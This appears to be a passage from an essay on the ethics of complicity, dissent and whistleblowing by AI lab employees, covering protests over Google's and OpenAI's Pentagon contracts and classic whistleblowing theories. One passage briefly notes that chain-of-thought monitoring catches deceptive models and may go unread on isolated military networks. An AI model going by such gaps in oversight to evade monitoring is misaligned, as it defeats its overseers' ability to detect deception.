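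The strength of the objection also depends on the job. When a researcher who improves training methods resigns, she may harm the lab and herself but not the public, because she has stopped adding to the risk. But if a safety researcher who can delay a dangerous release resigns because she cannot bear any connection with the company, the people she was protecting may be harmed. She owes them a better reason for leaving than her own peace of mind.

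## Internal dissent and the threat to leave

A safety researcher who decides that the public needs her inside the lab can still object to what the lab does. She can take a concern to her manager or the board, sign a petition, refuse particular work, or threaten to resign unless something changes. If the lab goes ahead anyway, as it often does, whether she is less complicit than a colleague who said nothing depends on how much her objection changed her own part in the work.

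### Losing the argument and keeping the job

People who argue against a decision and lose often feel that the decision isn't theirs, and some philosophers support them. Larry May argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1992) that people share responsibility for what their communities do partly through their attitudes, so a member who condemns a wrong can distance herself from it. Margaret Gilbert pointed out in *Who's to Blame?* (2006) that a group can be to blame without every member being to blame, since one of them may have fought the decision. Company law in Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, has a similar rule. Directors who approve an unlawful dividend may have to repay it themselves, but a director who opposed it can escape liability by having her dissent written into the minutes.

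A director who votes against a dividend contributes nothing to it, because her vote is all she had to contribute. An engineer, however, contributes training methods. If she sends her manager a fierce memo but keeps improving those methods, the lab gets the same improvement as it would have without the memo. Henry David Thoreau made this complaint in 1849 about Americans who disapproved of slavery and the war with Mexico but went on obeying and paying their government, calling them "undoubtedly its most conscientious supporters".

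Kutz would agree with Thoreau, because the engineer who objects and returns to her desk still intends to do her part in building the next model. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, her objection lowers S, because it is good evidence that she doesn't share the lab's purpose, but R × B × C stays the same. If her contribution scores 10, as in the earlier example, and enthusiasm for the project would have added 3, objecting lowers her total from 13 to 10. But once she has written a memo on why the plan is dangerous, she can't say later that she didn't know.

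Dissent reduces a person's contribution when part of that contribution is her good name. A safety researcher whose presence reassures regulators can take that reassurance away by saying publicly that she disagrees. If she objects only in private, the reassurance remains, as it did with Thomson's domesticated dissenters.

Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a pattern for their own laws since 1962, an accomplice can escape liability if she ends her complicity before the crime takes place and also makes her earlier help useless, warns the police in time, or otherwise makes a proper effort to prevent the crime. This holds even if the crime still happens. By this standard, an employee who objects sincerely and keeps working has made an effort but has not ended her help.

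Raising a concern or signing a petition therefore counts mainly towards an employee's duty to help prevent the harm. It counts most when managers lack the information or don't know how many of their staff are worried. If managers listen but refuse to change course, she has met the duty only if she could not reasonably be expected to try anything more, and an employee of a frontier lab usually has other options.

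### Refusing particular work

Refusing a task reduces an employee's own contribution, which signing a petition does not. In 2018 nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from everyone else's and that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that their managers postponed the feature. Google later built an air-gapped cloud and now sells it to governments, so the nine delayed the work without preventing it, but they didn't build it when the company asked them to.

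General-purpose AI makes it harder to refuse particular work. Improving the reasoning of Gemini, Google's main family of models, improves it for every customer at once. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unnamed Google DeepMind researcher who worried that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people without enough oversight, but who had no military task to refuse. An engineer who fears a catastrophe is in much the same position, unless the danger is concentrated in one project she can avoid, such as an effort to have models improve their own successors.

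Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in DeepMind's London office, joined in 2023 and worked on AI to route power through the electrical grid more efficiently. The day after news broke in April 2026 of Google's deal with the Pentagon, she stopped all work by combining sick leave with holiday, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She resigned that October. No employer will tolerate a total refusal to work for long, so a person who refuses everything has in effect started to leave.

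Some of her colleagues want an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds. This was one of the demands DeepMind's UK staff made in May 2026, when they asked the company to recognise two unions. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98 per cent of voters backed the bid, but only members of one union could vote. DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot. Roughly 1,000 staff would be eligible for representation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

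Even if the unions win, they may not get the right to refuse. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company argues staff can bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. British law gives this argument some support, because when a union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more.

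A right of this kind would also need a limit. British doctors, nurses and midwives have had a right to refuse to participate in abortions since 1967. In 2014 two Catholic midwives who supervised a labour ward in Glasgow argued in the Supreme Court that this right also covered supervising staff who took part. The court disagreed and limited the right to hands-on work. A similar rule at a lab would let an engineer refuse to train a model for targeting weapons, but not refuse to manage the people who trained it or to maintain the computers they used.

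An employee who refuses a task contributes less than she would have by doing it, even if her manager gives it to someone else. On Gardner's account, she is not accountable for the task at all, provided she doesn't help her replacement with it. On Kutz's account, she still participates in the lab's larger project for as long as she does any other work there.

### Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

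Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, tried nearly every form of dissent between January and April 2026. In January, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the department. He objected to these sales, not to the building of advanced AI, and wanted Google to stop them. On 9 February he wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly condemned the killings. Dean suggested emailing three chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. Turner did so, and none of them replied.

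The campaign grew at the end of February, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to drop the contract terms that barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful use", and Google was negotiating too. Turner feared that "lawful" would exclude very little, because legislators had written the surveillance laws without AI in mind. He also thought that on an isolated military network, nobody with the right training was likely to be reading a model's chain of thought, the running notes it makes while it works. Reading those notes is one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model.

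On 26 February he posted in an internal discussion channel, calling on Google to stand with Anthropic, and over 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He approached them privately about a petition, and about 250 staff signed within a day or two. Turner thought executives had learned to withstand petitions, so he addressed this one to Dean, to show that colleagues would back Dean if he acted.

In early March he helped gather signatures for an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court their views on a case. Anthropic had sued after the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. Employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI signed the brief in a personal capacity. Turner recruited eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind and also persuaded Dean to sign. On 18 March the *New York Times* reported that the brief had added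 to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. They feared that it might abandon a military contract, as it had after staff protests in 2018.

Turner used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal that Google could put to the Pentagon. It required human control over each use of force and ruled out using AI to turn bulk data into files on people who were not already under investigation. It allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule it but would have to disclose this to the company's AI staff once a year. Turner included some less important provisions that he could concede in negotiation.

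Turner took the proposal to lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Turner pressed the senior staff for a decision and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but got no reply.

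At the end of April over 600 Google employees, Turner among them, asked Pichai to reject all classified work. The signatories included some 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Almost immediately the press reported that Google had signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement stated that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11.45 at night. He wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he could not do any more work after that. He left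 on 9 June without another job.

### Why he wanted one person instead of a hundred

Turner based his strategy on how hard different employees would be to replace. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. Ten such people might be enough, or perhaps just one if it was Dean, who had joined as roughly the thirtieth employee and was one of the leaders of Gemini. In the game described earlier, L, the company's loss from a departure, is small for most engineers but was probably enormous for Dean.

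He also thought large coalitions were easy to break up. If several senior people tell the chief executive that they will all resign, he can offer the most valuable of them a $15 million retention bonus. When a few accept, the others learn that the group is smaller than they had thought, and each concludes that resigning alone would achieve nothing. Suppose each member has a one-in-five chance of giving in to such an offer. The chance that everyone holds out is then about 33 per cent for a group of five and about 1 per cent for a group of twenty. This exaggerates the problem, since sixteen resignations out of twenty would still hurt the company, but a few defections are enough to make the remaining members doubt one another.

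A plan that relies on one person has the opposite weakness, because it depends entirely on what that person decides. Turner wanted Dean to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed. Turner thinks Dean never did, because he would have expected such a threat to get at least some binding limits into the contract. That inference is weak. The Pentagon had told all its AI contractors to accept "any lawful use" by July, so Dean could have made the threat and Google could still have decided that refusing would be worse than losing him. But OpenAI had obtained somewhat firmer wording a few weeks earlier, so the terms were not completely fixed.

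Dean did leave Google in August, along with several other prominent researchers. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive at the same time. Dean and his colleagues were founding a company, and no public evidence connects his departure with the military contract. Dean said Pichai held several meetings to try to keep the group. Turner was therefore probably right that Google's chief executive would go to great lengths to keep a handful of people, but nobody knows whether he would have given up a Pentagon contract for them.

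Turner had another argument for expecting senior people to act. DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean signed a pledge in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks that a signatory whose company then sells its AI without binding limits has three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that he no longer holds it, or quit. If he stays and says nothing, the company learns that people like him will not act even when it crosses their clearest line. That makes the next such promise less credible and weakens his colleagues' threats as well as his own.

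The same reasoning applies to a threat to resign. If an employee threatens to resign, doesn't get the change she wanted, and stays, she is no less complicit than before, and her manager has learned to ignore the next person who makes the same threat. If she does resign, her contribution ends, and only the work she did in the meantime is in question. Turner went on working for about three months while he campaigned. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that work still counts against him, but the chance of changing the contract could outweigh it, partly because the campaign had a natural end, which came when Google signed.

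### Google's side and other witnesses

Most of this story comes from Turner, who wrote it after resigning in protest. He declined to quote private conversations, and he told readers to take into account that they could not check his descriptions of them. Other sources confirm the outline but differ on some details. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* counted more than 100 signatures on the petition to Dean. Turner's figure is 250, and the newspaper may have counted earlier.

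Google had told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and planned to continue. It could also argue that OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that refusing carried serious legal and commercial risks, as Anthropic had found. A spokesperson later told the BBC that the company reviews its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, gives employees safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026) reported this statement in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, "I am ashamed of my work". Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid to speak in case of retaliation. Both accounts could be true, since employees can fear for their careers despite a policy against retaliation.

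Internal review at Google sometimes stops a project. Bloomberg reported that the company withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an ethics review. Turner accepted this as evidence that the review has some force, but he objected that under a contract for any lawful use, nobody at Google would learn of the particular uses a review might reject.

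People who support the deal can also deny that it was wrong, which would leave nothing to be complicit in. Armed forces in a democracy answer to elected officials, and many people would rather have those officials decide how to defend the country than a company's research staff. Hassabis has said that the world has become more dangerous and that AI companies need to work with governments. If that view is right, Turner lost a legitimate disagreement about policy.

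A few others left over the same issue. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported the resignation of a Google director in June. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them, which is close to Turner's description.

### Project Maven

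Google's staff had won a similar fight eight years earlier. In 2018, employees learned that the company was supplying Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired. It then published AI principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Later that year it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would be consistent with those principles.

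The campaign by Google staff against Maven is the clearest success AI staff have had against their own employer, but Maven continued, and the software company Palantir took over much of the work. Google's withdrawal would have satisfied an engineer who objected only to being complicit, but it did very little to protect the people under the drones. Google's promise on weapons and surveillance also had no legal force, and in February 2025 the company removed that passage from its published principles.

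A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise again. Layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened the position of ordinary engineers. When staff wrote to Pichai in April 2026, some of their colleagues had not heard of the letter or the deal.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

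The most powerful collective threat AI lab employees have made was meant to reinstate a chief executive, not to make AI safer. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign, and warning that the signatories might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days before. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

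The threat worked because it avoided the weakness Turner worried about. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, so the signatories risked little by leaving, and a bonus was unlikely to tempt them to abandon their colleagues. They could also see that nearly everybody else had signed. Without its staff, OpenAI would have been worth almost nothing. In their letter, the signatories accused the directors of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", which suggests the directors had considered accepting even that.

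The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign and that nobody really wanted to work for Microsoft. A threat can therefore succeed even if many of the people making it hope not to carry it out, as long as the other side can't be sure they won't.

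The directors who lost their seats sat on a nonprofit board whose formal job was to put OpenAI's mission before its profits. Someone who signed the letter in 2023 and has since concluded that the company is reckless therefore has more to answer for, because her signature helped remove people who could restrain it. She can fairly reply that the board had told staff almost nothing about its reasons, and that if the staff had all moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same technology without any nonprofit above them. But internal dissent can still add to a person's complicity as well as reduce it.

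### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In the same week of February 2026 that Turner wrote his petition, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued mainly that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only while staff at each company did not know their rivals' views. They asked the leaders of both companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

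The letter was a sensible response to the difficulty of forming coalitions. Many people will take a risk if enough others do, but they stay quiet because they can't tell how many others would. The organisers checked that each signatory worked at one of the companies but let people remain anonymous, which made it easier to show numbers. Anonymity also made the letter less threatening, because executives couldn't tell whether the company would miss the anonymous signatories, and in any case the signatories did not say that they would resign.

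On the first evening the letter had just over 200 signatures, about 160 from Google and 40 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) compared these numbers with the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company and an estimated workforce of under 10,000 at OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* soon reported over 450 signatures, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that the total eventually approached 1,000. Most of Google's staff don't work on AI, so the share of all employees who signed understates the support among those who do. Still, it was far below the nine in ten who had signed at OpenAI in 2023.

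Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman said the next day that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It claimed that the deal protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Altman spent the weekend defending the agreement online, which Fortune (2026) thought was partly to calm his own employees. By Monday he had conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He sent staff a message with additional wording, which TechSpot reproduced. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company would add explicit prohibitions on domestic surveillance of Americans.

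Some customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, and protesters had covered the pavement outside OpenAI's offices in chalk, so nobody can separate the staff's influence from theirs. But the change did show up in a comparison of contracts. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's did not, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract. The concession did not satisfy everyone, and by 10 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had left over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026).

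### When voice has moved a lab

| Case | What staff did | What giving way would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed a petition and about a dozen resigned | One small contract, and perhaps larger ones later | Google let the contract expire |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | The directors' seats, but nothing to the business | Altman returned |
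| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Hundreds signed a joint letter with Google staff while the public protested | New wording in a contract | OpenAI added limits on surveillance |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | About 250 signed one petition and over 600 another, and a few resigned | Possible retaliation by the government | Google signed without binding limits |

Google's potential losses from giving way to employees seem to explain its decisions better than the number of signatures does. Google told its staff in 2018 that Maven was worth about $9 million, a trivial sum for the company, although leaked emails later revealed hopes of $250 million a year. In 2026 it had watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from military contractors for refusing the same terms. Fear of similar punishment probably influenced Google more than the six hundred signatures did.

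Concessions that demand little of a company are therefore the easiest to win, and sometimes one person is enough. When Liguori resigned, she published DeepMind's employment contract, which forbade researchers from ever disparaging the company. After the bad publicity, Steinhorn reported, DeepMind began considering changes to the clause, including in existing contracts. The company did not change its dealings with the Pentagon.

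Timing also matters. The OpenAI staff of 2023 acted while the directors could still easily reverse their decision, and the court brief raised doubts about Google while the Pentagon was still choosing its suppliers. Once a company has signed a contract, it can reopen it only by breaking its word, unless the customer is willing to renegotiate, as the Pentagon was with OpenAI. Turner's proposal failed even though it was ready about six weeks before Google signed. Nobody with the power to adopt it had promised to act by a fixed date.

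People close to the industry disagree about whether staff are gaining or losing leverage. The Google employees who spoke to Nolan thought they were losing it, as companies cut jobs and expect AI to replace engineers. Those who spoke to Steinhorn pointed out that DeepMind's researchers are scarce, that the company worries about losing them, and that it has not laid anyone off for years. Both accounts could be true if ordinary engineers have become easier to replace and leading researchers have become harder to replace, as Turner assumed. The union's supporters want to organise now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable as well.

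All four campaigns concerned a customer, a contract or a chief executive. None asked a lab to stop building more powerful models. When lab employees raised the issue of the pace of development in July 2026, they addressed the US government instead of their employers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. An engineer who thinks the whole project is wrong has no precedent for winning that argument from inside. She has a better chance with a demand that would be much easier for the lab to meet than losing her and a few colleagues. She could ask for an alarm that stops a training run automatically, or for outside testers to see a model before its release. If the lab agrees, the public is a little safer, but she is still helping to build the models.

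## When whistleblowing is permitted or required

If a lab refuses what its staff ask for, an employee can take her concern outside the company. She might blow the whistle by revealing something the lab has kept private, such as a failed safety test, or give a public warning by saying how dangerous she thinks the work is without revealing any secrets. Philosophers have written mostly about whistleblowing. They ask when an employee may do it, because it breaks a confidence and can hurt innocent colleagues, and when she must, because it can save lives.

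### De George's five conditions

The standard theory comes from Richard De George, a business ethicist who wrote in 1981 about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the passages that set out his five conditions. In short:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told her superiors about her concerns.
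3. If they did not satisfy her, she has tried every channel inside the company, including the board of directors.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

An employee may go public if conditions 1 to 3 hold, and she must if all five do. Reporting internally gives the company a chance to fix the problem or show her that she has misunderstood it. Documents and a good chance of success are required only for a duty to go public, because she may choose to risk her career when success is unlikely, but nobody else can insist that she does.

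TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a later, looser version. The employee needs to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable, given the danger to others and to herself. She needs good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at reasonable cost, rather than strong evidence that it will work. Employees rarely have such strong evidence in advance, so the looser wording makes the duty apply much more often.

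Ford's engineers offered their managers several ways to protect the Pinto's tank, according to the textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits*. The most expensive would have cost about $10 a car. The engineers also calculated that the Pinto was no less safe than other small American cars, and Ford launched it in 1971 without the changes. De George thought the engineers had done their duty by telling management and were not obliged to make the company accept their own standard of safety.

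### Davis's three paradoxes

Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that the standard theory does not fit the people everyone regards as whistleblowers. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger the next day because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Boisjoly then told a presidential commission what had happened that evening, though his employer did not want him to. Davis counted only this testimony as whistleblowing, because Boisjoly was doing his job when he argued against the launch.

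The paradox of burden is that the usual duty to prevent harm applies when helping requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers sacrifice a great deal. After Boisjoly testified, Thiokol gave him the title of seal redesign coordinator but secretly kept him away from NASA, and his career in rocketry soon ended. Others have lost their jobs or gone to prison. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) therefore asks whether we should consider whistleblowing beyond the call of duty.

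The paradox of missing harm is that a whistleblower may have no serious harm left to prevent. When Boisjoly testified, the astronauts were dead and NASA had grounded the other shuttles. He could still prevent a false record of the accident. A false record is wrong, but calling it a serious harm stretches "harm" to mean little more than "wrong".

The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about. Anyone who knows this will rarely have good reason to expect success, which De George requires for a duty to speak, so on his conditions almost nobody would have that duty.

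Davis concluded that the duty comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in words that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes. On his complicity theory, a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act for it, when six conditions hold:

1. What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
2. She is a voluntary member of it.
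3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
4. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she does not speak out, though it may contribute even if she does.
5. She has good grounds for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

This removes the paradox of burden because people must often sacrifice more to avoid doing wrong than to do good. A man entitled to keep his savings rather than spend them on rescuing strangers still may not rob strangers to protect those savings. This also removes the paradox of missing harm, since misleading a commission is wrong even if nobody else dies. Boisjoly had worked on the seals, and if he had kept quiet, Thiokol could have used his work to support a misleading account. The theory also has no condition about the whistleblower's success.

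It also does not require employees to report to their superiors first. This is less reckless than it looks, because an employee who has never asked her managers for their reasons will seldom have good grounds for thinking that the company is doing serious wrong. In most cases, then, she will have to talk to them anyway.

### Kline's defence of the standard theory

Kline (2006) replied in *On complicity theory* that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory or misreadings of well-known cases, including Challenger and the Pinto. The cases do give De George's position a good deal of support.

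Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, quotes De George as writing that we must prevent great harm to a great many people "even at considerable expense to ourselves". So on De George's view, Boisjoly's losses don't show that he had no duty. Bellaby himself thinks that if blowing the whistle would harm someone enough, they no longer have a duty to do it but still have the right.

Later crews could still have been harmed, because NASA had grounded the shuttles but not retired them, and they flew again in 1988. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who approved the launch had not known all the facts, and that they would very probably have refused if they had. New seals would not have fixed that decision process, so Boisjoly's account of the evening before the launch could help protect those crews.

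The Ford Pinto case is the best evidence against the paradox of failure. In 1977 someone, apparently an engineer, leaked a summary of Ford's cost calculations to the press. Scholars have since argued that the document concerned a different kind of accident, but the publicity helped bring about a recall in 1978, which cost Ford over $130 million. General Motors kept a similar flaw in its pickup trucks secret until 1992, and none of its engineers spoke out. One successful leak doesn't show that leaks usually work, so the paradox of failure holds up better than the other two.

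Kline thinks the complicity theory fails mainly because it cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers. A disclosure can damage a company's reputation, put its staff out of work and lose its shareholders money. It would be odd for the public to accept all this so that one employee could end her complicity, but it makes sense if whistleblowers prevent harm.

A defender of Davis can reply that society's reason for protecting a witness can differ from the witness's reason for speaking. For example, the police may protect a getaway driver because his testimony will convict the gang, but he owes that testimony because he drove the car. More recently, *Obligatory whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) also bases civil servants' duty to disclose government wrongdoing on their complicity in it.

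A harder question for the complicity theory is why complicity creates a duty to speak rather than a duty to stop, which an engineer could meet by resigning silently. The best answer is that the lab keeps using her work after she leaves, and she can still tell people what it is doing.

### Integrity, office and state secrets

In a 2010 essay on whistleblowing and moral integrity, the business ethicist George Brenkert proposed a middle way. He argued that people can have a responsibility to report because of their position. The wrong must be significant, others must not already be putting it right, and the employee must know something about it that others don't because of her privileged relation to the organisation. She can have this responsibility even if she didn't contribute to the wrong. Whether she should speak, all things considered, depends on her integrity, meaning how speaking or keeping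 silent fits with her other commitments and the person she is trying to be.

Brenkert's account fits an engineer with children and a mortgage better than a flat rule does. It also makes her duty depend on what her colleagues do. If twenty people know about the hidden test, each can hope that another will report it, but all of them remain responsible until one does. The appeal to integrity needs a limit, however, because someone who cares most about a quiet life could say that staying silent is consistent with her commitments.

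The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola give less weight to individual conscience. In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, they hold that whistleblowing as a personal act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. It becomes a duty when it is part of how an institution holds its members to account. A bookkeeper who queries a false invoice is doing her job, and so is an official who reports that a colleague has misused his powers. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) write that the purpose of the practice is to let the organisation correct itself. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021) add in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* that an institution's own members should be the main overseers of its conduct.

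This account fits a frontier lab that has published a safety policy. An employee who runs the lab's safety tests and finds that managers have ignored the policy has a duty to report them, even if a catastrophe is unlikely. But the account is little help to an engineer who objects to the whole project, because the lab is doing what it set out to do and has no malfunction to correct.

Jing objects that the account relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well, and gives intelligence agencies as a counterexample. AI labs fall in between, since they publish safety reports but hide many of their methods from competitors. Another critique, *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, holds that disclosure should remain a last resort and points out that people at different levels of a hierarchy have different power to stop a wrong. A head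 of research therefore has much less excuse for keeping quiet than someone hired last month.

State secrets raise a further problem. In a democracy, elected officials and the people they appoint decide what to classify, and someone who leaks a classified document replaces their judgement with her own. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls this political vigilantism. She thinks it can be justified on three conditions:

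1. The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
2. The whistleblower has tried lawful means first, unless they would be useless.
3. She takes serious precautions to limit the harm that her disclosure might do.

These conditions make a leak permissible but not obligatory. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, explains that a leak needs more justification than a protest because publishing a secret undoes the decision to keep it, while a protester who blocks a road is only asking the authorities to change a decision.

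An engineer who reveals a frontier lab's private test results breaks a promise and overrides her managers, but the charge of vigilantism hardly applies to her because voters never authorised the lab to keep those results private. The charge does apply if she reveals classified work, such as the work Google agreed to do for the Pentagon in 2026. Whistleblowers at any lab need to take precautions, because publishing a training method or a working cyberattack could help people more reckless than their employer.

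### The engineer under both theories

Suppose the engineer has emails proving that her lab's newest model passed its safety tests only because managers dropped the ones it was failing. She has told her manager, the head of safety and the board, but the launch is going ahead. What she must do now depends on which theory of whistleblowing one accepts and on details that may be outside her control.

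| Situation | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| She has proof, and a regulator could delay the launch | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| She has proof, but nobody is likely to act on it | May disclose | Must disclose |
| She thinks the whole project is wrong, but has no documents | May speak | Must speak, if she is right and has good grounds |
| The lab's cook finds the proof, and a regulator could act | Must disclose | Little or no duty, since cooking barely contributes |

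If nobody will act on the engineer's disclosure, De George excuses her from making it because it would not prevent the harm. Davis does not excuse her, because her methods are in the model whether or not anyone acts. The complicity theory doesn't explain why the cook, who has done nothing wrong, surely ought to forward an email if that could stop a dangerous launch. The two theories are compatible, and an employee could have a duty under both.

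A company that hides failed tests deceives its customers and the public even if its project is a good one. Many of the engineer's colleagues who think the labs' work is justified could therefore agree that she should report the emails. They could still deny that she has any duty to oppose the building of advanced AI, because both theories give her that duty only if her belief that it is harmful or wrong is true.

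### When the danger is a probability

De George wrote about products that "will" do harm, but an engineer who fears an AI catastrophe usually thinks only that there is some chance of one. If the chance is 1 per cent and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million. US regulators linked 27 deaths to Pinto fires after rear-end crashes. A theory that covers the Pinto but excludes AI risk because that risk is uncertain would be hard to defend.

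Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, explicitly include conduct that is only a potential danger to the public interest. *Confidentiality and its limits* sets a much higher bar for breaking a client's confidence: the threat must be major, clear, credible, imminent and nearly certain. By that standard, an engineer could speak out about a runaway AI only when it was probably too late. The chapter developed its rule for cases like a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone, where a false alarm can ruin the patient's life. Embarrassing a company is less serious than that, and the harm the engineer fears is far greater than a single killing, so she should not need to be nearly certain.

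The requirement for evidence is harder to meet. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with an excellent record put it at 0.38 per cent. If informed people differ by a factor of eight, the engineer can't have documents that would convince every reasonable observer of her own estimate.

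The night before the Challenger launch shows the problem with asking for such proof. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, first recommended against launching, then changed his mind after another manager told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He later told the commission that the engineers had always had to show NASA that the rocket was ready to fly, but that evening they had tried to prove that it wouldn't work. They couldn't, because they had no figures for how slowly the seals would close in the cold.

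The Challenger engineers could have convinced an impartial observer that NASA was about to launch at a temperature far outside its experience, even though they didn't know whether the seals would hold. An engineer at an AI lab can meet De George's demand for evidence in the same way. She needs to show that the company is being reckless, for instance by ignoring its own tests, but she doesn't need to show that disaster will follow.

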